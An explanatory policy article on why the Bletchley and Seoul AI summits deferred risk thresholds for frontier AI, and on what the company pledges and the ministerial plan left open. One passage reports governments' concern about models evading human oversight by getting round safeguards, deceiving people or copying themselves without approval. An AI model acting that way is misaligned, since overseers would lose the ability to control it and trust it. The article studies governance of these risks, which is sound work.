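# Why the AI summits put off the details of their safety commitments, and whether such agreements can hold anyone to account

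## What are the AI summits, and what does it mean to defer the terms of an agreement?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and invited experts discuss how to govern artificial intelligence, especially the most capable systems. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more have followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, governments and companies agreed on the aim of managing severe risks from advanced AI but left most of the working details for later, as negotiators in many fields do. Whether anyone can hold the signatories to such an agreement depends a good deal on what they left open and who was supposed to settle it.

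| Date | Host | Name | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
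| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration |
| June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | None yet |

The Seoul meeting has three entries because different people signed each text. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are pledges by companies, sixteen at first and four more later. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the original group, which included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China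 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

### Declarations and pledges without a treaty

None of these documents is a treaty, which would bind the states that joined it under international law and make them legally responsible for any breach. A political declaration records what governments think and intend, and a government that ignores one risks little more than embarrassment. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023), expresses the countries' views and intentions with the verbs "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" and "note". The New Delhi declaration, as published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is more explicit that it is not binding. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding".

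The companies' pledges are similar. Their opening paragraph calls them "voluntary commitments" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). A company that breaks a pledge does not break the law unless a law separately requires the same conduct.

A text's legal force is separate from its precision. A company can volunteer to publish a particular document by a particular day, which is precise but not legally binding. A treaty can legally require its members to take "appropriate measures" without making clear exactly what they must do.

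The summits also lack the institutions that usually support a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, contrasts them with the UN climate conferences. Countries first concluded a climate treaty, which set up a secretariat, a permanent office that handles day-to-day work and now organises the annual conferences. The AI summits started without a founding agreement or a permanent office and still have neither. Each host government does most of the work for its own summit, and a different government then starts on the next one.

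The host also sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. The UK invited 28 participants to the ministerial day at Bletchley Park, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The focus has changed with the host. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* sums it up as existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity) at Bletchley Park, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. The choice of host follows no published procedure. Tech Policy Press's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, which leaves little time for anyone outside government to prepare.

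Velasco and colleagues credit this looseness with winning political support early on, since heads of government will put effort into an event they can shape. They also argue that a regular meeting is useful as a deadline, and point to the companies that promised in Seoul to present their risk management plans in Paris. But they warn that when the host sets the agenda, topics can shift sharply from year to year, and important work may lapse if the new host has other priorities. They recommend a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, and joint planning by three successive hosts.

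That warning applies especially to a decision that one summit has left to a later one. The government that inherits the decision may not have wanted it, and no rule obliges that government to put it on the agenda. Eighteen months after the first memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

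### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and risk thresholds

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about biology, while a narrow one might only play chess or read X-rays. The countries at Bletchley Park also counted certain narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but the companies in Seoul did not. Under either definition, the models that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly.

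A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. Under the Seoul commitments, it should cover how the company looks for such risks, at what point it would consider them intolerable, how it would guard against them, and what it would do if a model reached that point anyway. Some companies had written one before they were asked to, including OpenAI, which adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

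A risk threshold is the level at which a risk counts as severe or intolerable unless someone reduces it. For example, a company could base its threshold on a capability the ministers in Seoul named, a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as a terrorist group, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the company would test whether people without specialist training get further with the model's help than without it. It could release the model if the help was trivial, but if the help was meaningful, it would have to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests or restricting who may use it, until the remaining risk was below the threshold. The signatories of the Seoul commitments promised "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if no safeguard is good enough.

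Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "meaningfully", since even a textbook or a search engine helps a little. Somebody has to choose who takes the test, which tasks they attempt, what they may use for comparison, and how large an improvement is too large. The company commitments also allow thresholds based on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. A model with dangerous knowledge and excellent safeguards might therefore cross a capability threshold but stay well below one based on the estimated chance of harm.

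### Putting off the terms

Deferred specification means agreeing on a commitment now and leaving the terms needed to apply it to a later meeting, body or document. The parties know that these terms are missing and have some plan for supplying them. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the company pledges, had the subheading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France".

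For example, a factory owner might promise the neighbouring town to keep emissions "at a safe level" and agree with the town council to set that level together next year. This is deferred specification, but small changes to the arrangement would put it outside the definition.

If the owner promises a safe level and neither side means to return to the subject, the promise is merely vague, and the town has no later date on which to ask for the missing figure. Much of the language in summit declarations is vague in this way. The countries at Bletchley Park affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and set no date for deciding what counts as human-centric. Such wording is useful because governments that disagree about a great deal can all sign it.

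Or suppose that the owner and the council leave the figure to the regional environment agency and agree in advance to accept whatever it decides. This is delegation, because the agency has the power to set the limit without going back to them, even though nobody knows the limit on the day of signing. If the agency could only draft a proposal for both sides to approve, the arrangement would still be a deferral, and it could still fail because the two sides might not agree on the draft.

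The owner might also keep the right to decide what "safe" means. This is discretion, and its risk is different. The owner will probably set a figure, since doing so requires nobody else's consent, but it may be one that is very easy to meet.

In Seoul, the ministers simply deferred the thresholds, planning to work with companies and researchers on proposals before the summit in France. The companies combined deferral with discretion. They set the French summit as their deadline, but each would choose its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that included home governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore meet the deadline and still publish a threshold that its models would hardly ever reach.

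An agreement that defers its terms contains two promises. The factory owner has promised to keep emissions safe, and to come back next year and define "safe". The owner could break one promise while keeping the other, either by running a clean factory but refusing to attend the meeting, or by attending, signing a limit and then exceeding it. Until a numerical limit is set, the promise to return is much easier to check.

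### The six parts of an operational term

The owner and the council still have to agree on an operational term, meaning a term that makes it possible to apply the commitment. A complete one states who must act, what they must do or not exceed, how to measure it, by when, who judges, and what happens if they breach it. The table compares the factory's current pledge with a complete version, using invented figures.

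| Part | The pledge today | The finished pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "The factory" | The company that holds the operating licence, and any later owner |
| What | Emissions "at a safe level" | At most 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust gas |
| Measured how | Open | A sensor in every chimney, a daily average, and a yearly check by an outside laboratory |
| By when | Open, though the talks are due next year | From 1 January of the year after the talks |
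| Judged by whom | Open | The town's environmental inspector, who receives the raw readings |
| With what consequence | Open | A public notice for the first breach, a payment to the town for the second, closure of the production line for the third |

People who argue about such pledges tend to argue about the number, but the number is worth little without the other terms. If a limit of 20 milligrams is a yearly average, the factory can pollute heavily for two weeks and make up for it by running cleanly the rest of the year, which a daily average would prevent. If the only sensor is in the main chimney, the owner has a reason to send the worst of the smoke up another one. And if the pledge doesn't say whether "the factory" includes future owners, a company that buys the plant can argue that it never promised anything.

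A deferred pledge has two deadlines, one for finishing the terms and one for when the limit starts to apply. If the parties set only the first, they could specify the limit fully and never bring it into force.

Accountability means having to answer to someone who can respond, so it depends most on the judge and the consequence. If the owner's own staff decide whether the factory has met the limit, the arrangement leaves more to the owner's discretion, however exact the number. The consequence could be a fine or a notice in the newspaper, which may hurt more if the company sells to local customers. It must be settled beforehand, because otherwise the town has to negotiate the penalty with the owner when the owner is least willing to agree to one.

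The same parts apply to a threshold for help with biological weapons. The "what" is the level of help that counts as meaningful, and the "measured how" is the trial with untrained volunteers. A company that chooses the level, designs the trial and marks the results controls three of the six parts.

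## What did Bletchley and Seoul leave to be settled later?

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would keep meeting about it. Six months later, the governments and companies in Seoul identified a missing term, the risk threshold, and planned to work on it before the Paris summit. The companies and the governments took on different versions of this work and worded them quite differently.

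### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The the firmest part is a shared description of the danger. In the text on the UK government's website, the countries accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they attributed the risk partly to how little anyone understands what these models can do.

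The countries then set themselves two tasks. The first was to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a scientific understanding of them. The second was to build "respective risk-based policies", which meant that each country would write its own. They added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, and that they would collaborate "as appropriate". They wanted more transparency from developers, better ways to measure and test models, and more expertise inside government, but set no minimum for any of these.

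The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies and other initiatives, "including future international AI Safety Summits". They looked forward to meeting again in 2024 but did not list any decisions for that meeting to make. The declaration does not use the word "threshold".

Most of the Bletchley Declaration is vague rather than deferred, because the countries planned to meet again but didn't name any terms to settle when they did. Fortune (2023) reported the lack of firm commitments that day and said it was to be expected in a first declaration that was also a compromise between rivals.

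### The chair's list of unfinished business

The UK, as host, published a much more specific list the next day. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants had raised "more ambitious policies" and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France. The list has eight entries, and several concern matters that the declaration avoids:

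- Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation.
- Governments might presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. They could apply this to all current models or only to those above certain capability thresholds, which would then work as "gates" before release.
- Governments might test models early in training, as well as before and after release.
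- Governments might set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users, measured in a way that others can reproduce.
- AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch".

The remaining entries cover open-source models, interference in elections and the fair distribution of AI's benefits.

The proposal for gates already contains much of an operational term: a trigger (the capability threshold), a burden of proof (on the developer) and a consequence (no release). However, the UK did not record who proposed it or who objected. The participants agreed only to discuss these ideas again, which they could do without deciding anything. The summary was the chair's account of the meeting, so no other government had put its name to the list.

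A smaller group went a little further on testing. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met ten AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments accepted a growing role in seeing that someone outside the company tests frontier models before and after release. They also planned to "develop in due course shared standards in this area". This is a real deferral, because the governments knew they lacked a common standard for the tests. But they set no deadline, so it is hard to say when a government would be late.

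Seven developers had published their safety policies a few days before the Bletchley summit, and participants pressed the rest of the industry to do the same. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised in writing to do something similar.

### The companies' eight paragraphs

The first duty in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is the only one with a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France, to show that it was developing and deploying its models responsibly. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that only three of the sixteen signatories had a framework by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, signed on 7 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). By December 2025, twelve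 of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Both the original and AGORA's copy then have eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability, and VII and VIII cover transparency.

Under **Paragraph I**, a company must assess a model's risks before deploying it, but before and during training only "as appropriate". It could therefore wait until training is over, although participants at Bletchley Park had discussed having governments test models early in training runs. The company should also consider results from outside evaluators, again "as appropriate".

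**Paragraph II** covers thresholds. Each company must set out the point at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, check whether a model has crossed that point, and monitor how close it is to doing so. The rest of the paragraph uses the softer word "should". The company should take advice from trusted actors, align its thresholds with relevant international agreements its home government has joined, and explain how it chose them. It should also give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. These examples could be very useful to outsiders, because a company that has described such a situation in advance will find it awkward to tolerate one later.

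The phrase "deemed intolerable" leaves open who decides what is intolerable. In practice the company decides, because, as Alaga and colleagues point out, no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and each developer sets its own. The companies also didn't promise to make their thresholds comparable or "interoperable". Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, argued in the UK government's announcement of the pledges that thresholds need to be interoperable so that safety at one company also protects people elsewhere.

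Under **Paragraph III**, the company is expected to explain which safeguards it would use to keep risks within its thresholds, and how it would put them in place. These safeguards include changing how the model behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's permission.

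Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company must decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and may continue only if the company itself assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at expert-level help with making a nerve agent, and its tests show that a new model can provide such help. The company trains the model to refuse these requests, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases it. An outside chemist then finds that users can easily get around the refusals. The chemist may be right about the danger, but the company can answer that it made the assessment paragraph IV called for. The chemist could reply that the final promise, not to deploy if safeguards fail to keep the risk down,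 is about the actual risk, not the company's opinion of it. That is a fair reading, but the commitments don't assign anyone to decide between it and the company's.

**Paragraph V** commits the companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four paragraphs, including their methods for defining thresholds. They also promise to take account of new science, best practice and international standards. This puts off the details a second time, with no end date, because even published thresholds are supposed to improve as researchers learn more.

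Only paragraph VI comes under the heading that companies "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. It requires a company to follow paragraphs I to V, review its internal accountability arrangements, and assign staff and money to the work. This could make an engineer answerable to a manager, or a manager to the board, but it does not give anyone outside the company the job of judging whether the company has complied.

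Paragraph VII requires companies to tell the public how they are carrying out the earlier paragraphs. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Each company weighs its own secrets against that benefit. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

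**Paragraph VIII** commits a company to explaining "how, if at all", outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework. A company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

The governments did not take on that role either. In the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, the leaders only "note" the company commitments, though in the next paragraph they use the warmer "welcome" for their own agreement on safety research. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who led the international report on AI safety, was pleased that companies had promised to halt dangerous models, but said in the UK's announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary pledge.

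### Room to change, and the footnote on breaches

Between the opening promise and the eight paragraphs, the companies reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. They said they would publish updates explaining any change and the reasons for it. That right covers everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including the thresholds and the promise not to deploy. Only the three headings stay fixed, and they require only in very general terms that a company manage risks effectively, be accountable and be suitably transparent.

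Some flexibility is sensible when models change so quickly, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the company particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. But the clause lets a company loosen a threshold as easily as tighten it, without anyone's agreement and without announcing the change first.

Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks shows how much a company can change its framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic recognised that models might greatly enhance destructive cyberattacks, but wrote that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped the category without ever having set the threshold. The company still tests for these abilities, but its policy no longer commits it to respond to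 the results with particular safeguards. The Seoul wording permits such changes if the company explains them publicly.

The commitments' footnote on thresholds says, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the nearest the companies came to promising that others could check on them, and it rules out a threshold so vague that no evidence could show that a model had crossed it. But the companies did not specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a company arguably satisfies the footnote if its own staff can do it with confidential tests.

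Other industries have thresholds that are much easier to check against, because the limit is a stated number and an inspector can dispute only the estimate of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

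Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "sufficient uplift" (enough extra help to an attacker) and "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's depends instead on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. They also find that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't verify. The footnote allows both kinds of threshold, so two companies can comply with it and still give the public no way to compare them.

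It would be unfair to expect the companies to match aviation's precision straight away. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions on their own. They advise companies to use a limit on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to define how much risk is acceptable. The governments' half of the Seoul bargain would then matter more than the companies' half.

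The Seoul commitments slightly changed the definition of frontier AI. An earlier definition compared a model with "today's most advanced models", and the Seoul version drops "today's", so the frontier moves as models improve. This keeps the pledge current, but a model can leave its scope when competitors overtake it. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and no outside body decides which models those are.

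### The ministers' plan for thresholds

The ministers met on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes some of what a threshold would have to cover. Besides help with chemical or biological weapons, the ministers were concerned about models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without human approval. The statement also lists factors that assessors might consider, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards, how widely it is used and how it could be misused.

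The deferral comes near the end, in paragraph W3. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society groups to work out at what point a risk becomes severe without suitable safeguards, and to define which model capabilities could create such a risk. They do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" ahead of the Paris summit.

Each verb weakens the commitment. The governments had a plan to collaborate and an ambition to develop proposals for consideration, but they did not undertake to agree on a threshold, in Paris or anywhere else. If officials had circulated a draft in January 2025 and every government had ignored it, the governments would still have done what W3 describes.

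The UK government described the outcome in stronger terms than W3 did. In a press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, it described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but W3 does not call the thresholds shared. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", which goes well beyond proposing them. The press release does mention "the ambition of developing proposals", but not until the paragraph after the bolder claim.

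Journalists tended to repeat the bolder version. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the countries had "committed to developing shared risk thresholds", though it also noted that the statement lacked specifics. The Independent reported that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". A reader of either article could reasonably have expected a number, or at least an agreed definition, by February 2025, but the ministers had promised much less.

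The ministers' threshold also differed from the companies'. A company's threshold is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable without safeguards, and paragraph IV attaches a consequence to crossing it. The ministers were concerned with the earlier point at which a risk becomes severe, and W3 attaches no consequence to reaching it. Governments could therefore agree that a model posed a severe risk and still leave it on the market. Later writers have sometimes treated the two thresholds as the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, says the governments intended to define "these thresholds", meaning the companies' thresholds, and takes this as a sign that governments were ready to challenge limits the industry had set for itself.

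The thresholds had a due date but, unlike the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, no chair or writing team. The ministers discuss that report in the paragraph just before W3. At Bletchley Park, the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair its writing group, with advice from a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. An interim edition was ready for Seoul, and the ministers looked forward to the final one before Paris. They could have given the thresholds to a similar group, or to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test models. They planned for the institutes to share test data and work on testing guidelines, but did not ask them to draft thresholds.

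### The two deferrals compared

The table sets both Seoul deferrals against the six parts of an operational term.

| Part | The companies' pledge | The governments' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each company, for its own frontier models | 27 countries and the EU jointly, with no named drafter |
| What | Publish a safety framework and stay within its thresholds, which the company writes | Identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, with "proposals" as the only product |
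| Measured how | By a method the company chooses, though assessing a breach "should be possible" | Open, apart from a list of factors that assessors may consider |
| By when | Framework due by the Paris summit | Proposals due before the Paris summit, with no date for adopting them |
| Judged by whom | The company, with outside involvement optional | Open, with no forum to consider the proposals |
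| With what consequence | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold, but no penalty for breaking the pledge | None |

The companies' column is fuller mainly because their commitment specified who had to publish what, and by when. On the first day of the Paris summit, anyone could check a company's website to see whether it had published a framework. If it hadn't, the company was plainly at fault. The framework's contents were harder to criticise, because each company could set its own limits.

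It would have been hard to establish that the governments were late, because W3 does not require anyone to publish the proposals, so an outsider could not tell whether they existed. If they did not, all 28 signatories were equally responsible, and none had a particular duty to start writing. France had signed the statement and was to host the next summit, but the ministers gave it no special responsibility for the thresholds.

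China's position weakened the plan further. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and its representatives joined the ministers' discussions at the Seoul summit, but it did not sign the Ministerial Statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported at the time. Brazil and Ireland also backed the declaration but not the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand backed only the statement. China's absence matters most because it is home to some of the leading AI developers, one of which, Zhipu.ai, had signed the company pledge the day before.

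Paragraph II was supposed to link the two deferrals. Under it, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. If the ministers had gone on to agree on thresholds, Google or Mistral would have had a reason to adopt them, at least if a non-binding text counts as an "agreement". Zhipu.ai would not have had that reason unless China joined later, and neither would MiniMax and 01.ai, which signed the company pledge in 2025.

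Neither text includes a default term, a rule that applies if the parties never settle what they left open. The ministers could have adopted a provisional list of dangerous capabilities to use until they agreed on something better. The companies could have accepted a common minimum threshold for any signatory that missed the deadline. Without that minimum, a company that published nothing had no threshold, so its promise not to deploy a model above the threshold did not rule out any model.

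## Why were the details put off?

There is no record of a single decision to leave the details for later. Governments left some details open at Bletchley Park and others in Seoul, companies left out still others, and each may have had its own reasons. The signatories cited unsettled science. People who organised or followed the summits tend to blame the short timetable, the number of signatories and the lack of permanent staff. Sceptics infer from the signatories' conduct that postponement suited everyone who signed.

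### What the signatories wrote about the science

The UK Government called for more evidence from the start, writing in its summary of the Bletchley summit that future decisions on AI safety needed "appropriate evidence" to keep the public's trust. Ministers repeated this a week later in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and added that the summit's ambitions could not be "rooted in a single moment" because frontier AI was constantly changing. But summit participants also saw a "narrow window" for decisive action, because they expected considerably more powerful models within a year.

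In Seoul, the ministers opened paragraph W3 by acknowledging "the need to advance the science of AI safety", to gather more data on "certain risks", and to turn what they already knew into "proactive measures". They set out their plan for thresholds in the next sentence. They did not write that they were postponing the thresholds because the data were missing, although most readers will infer it.

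In paragraph 1.4, on models that might evade human oversight, the ministers were more specific about the missing data. They wanted more evidence on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. They named no such gap in the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons.

Donelan gave a similar account in her speech in Seoul. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, she described the period from Seoul to France as a second phase, which would advance the "nascent science" of testing frontier models. The scientific explanation is therefore on record, and connecting it to the thresholds takes only a short inference.

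### What the interim scientific report could tell the negotiators

The ministers could draw on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Bengio chaired. Seventy-five experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, had contributed to it in about six months. It described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" (Bengio, 2024).

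The findings of May 2024 were fairly reassuring about the dangers that most worried the ministers, at least for the models of the day. The few available studies found no clear evidence that models made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. Experts broadly agreed that these models could not escape human control, but disagreed about how plausible this was for later ones. The ministers could conclude that existing models were probably below any sensible threshold for these risks, but they could not tell where the threshold should be.

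That is a weak reason for waiting, since a threshold is meant to be in place before a model reaches it. Bengio saw an advantage in capability-based thresholds because people can observe them before anyone has developed the capabilities.

The difficulty of measuring risk was a more serious obstacle. Developers mainly assessed their models by trying them on various inputs, and these spot checks often missed hazards or made a model look more or less capable than it was. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could show that a model was able to produce a harmful answer, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or how much damage would follow. Methods for putting a number on the overall risk were "very nascent", so the ministers couldn't simply set a numerical limit of the kind used in the nuclear industry.

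The experts also had doubts about the capability thresholds that some companies had begun to use. They wanted more work on whether keeping to these thresholds would keep the risk acceptable, and on whether anyone could specify them accurately in advance. These doubts are the best support for the scientific explanation in any of the documents, because they apply to the method of setting thresholds as well as to any particular limit.

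The report did not cover everything the negotiators needed. Bengio's team did not comment on policy options, and left it to policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that remained ambiguous. The team also left out narrow AI because it had limited time to write. If the final edition kept to the same scope, it would give the ministers better evidence but no recommended limit, so governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

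### First drafts were possible

Three companies had already written thresholds despite the same unsettled science. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit.

The UK government had also shown that it could write detailed expectations for companies. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it released a 42-point outline of best practice, which was evidently precise enough for outsiders to grade companies against within days. One of the researchers who checked the six biggest AI companies against it reported in an article for the University of Cambridge that none met every standard. Meta and Amazon got lower grades than the others, and no company had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios.

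So the state of the science did not prevent anyone from writing a first draft, but it did make the drafts provisional. The companies have since revised theirs, and Anthropic dropped its category for cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), published almost two years after Seoul, still finds no perfect method for constructing a threshold, but it recommends going ahead pragmatically with a combination of capability tests, threat analysis and estimates of the likely damage.

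Agreeing on a common threshold was harder than drafting one. A company can adopt a threshold on its own and change it when it proves wrong. Governments that want a shared threshold must first agree on how much danger is too much, and more data alone will not settle that. Tech Monitor reported during the Seoul summit that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition.

Competition makes a common limit both more useful and harder to agree on. As Bengio explained, a developer that commits to strict standards on its own may fall behind less careful rivals, and a country with strict rules may lose companies to one with lax rules. A limit that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. But each government would have reason to care exactly where the limit fell, since the limit might restrain its own developers more than their foreign rivals. This last point is an inference,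 because no record shows the ministers arguing over particular limits.

The ministers could have named a drafter and a forum for the proposals without learning more about AI models, so uncertainty about the science also can't explain why they named neither.

### Short deadlines, many signatories and no staff

The timetable was tight. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the participants at Bletchley Park wanted a new summit every six months to keep pace with the technology. The UK had planned the next one as a "mini virtual Summit", but only the leaders met by video, and the ministers met in Seoul the next day. The Paris summit followed almost nine months later.

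A lack of staff to work on the thresholds seems to explain the delay more than a lack of time does. Six months is short for so many governments to negotiate a technical standard, but Bengio's team wrote a long scientific report in about the same time, with help from a secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The number of signatories probably mattered too. All 27 governments and the EU had to agree on the ministers' text. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Daily Sabah before the summit that governments had "some radically different approaches", and that it would be difficult to go beyond what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. Velasco and colleagues warned that a very large group can lose focus and struggle to agree, and proposed leaving the negotiations on advanced AI to a core group of countries. Without the negotiators' drafts, however, outsiders can't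 tell which governments, if any, objected to firmer wording.

Companies could refuse as well. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the designers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, because the pledge would be of limited use without them. Only Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the others may still have been interested.

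Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic AI safety commitments. The text closely resembled the Seoul pledge on transparency and on testing models for severe threats, and went further on data security and open-source models. But the Seoul pledge centres on red lines and what a company would do if it reached one, and the Chinese pledge does not. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Whatever the reason, the comparison suggests that many companies found it easier to promise tests than limits.

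The UK had little power to insist on details. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, points out that the country lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. The UK was also used to studying AI before regulating it. As early as 2016, a parliamentary committee called for careful scrutiny of AI systems but wanted further study before any regulation. When the UK hosted the first summit, it had not regulated frontier AI development at home. That left it poorly placed to demand binding limits from companies based abroad, though no document gives this as a reason for the soft wording.

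Finally, the ministers left the thresholds to the Paris summit, for which France planned a broader agenda. French officials told CSIS around the time of the Seoul summit that AI safety would be only one of five topics. CSIS thought it might be reduced to one part of the discussion on governance. South Korea and the UK had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul, and critics complained that this diluted the series' original purpose.

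These circumstances are well documented, and the organisers' experience suggests that they made agreement harder, but the claim that they caused the postponement is still an inference. A crowded negotiation may well explain why there was no agreement on a limit. It is a weaker explanation for why no government was asked to prepare a draft, since asking would have taken little time.

### Credit now, costs later

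Some observers saw less innocent reasons. Jamie Moles, a technical manager at the security company ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that the company pledge felt like "a classic case of empty promises". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported that experts and civil society groups welcomed the new emphasis on safety research, but that questions remained about whether the commitments went far enough.

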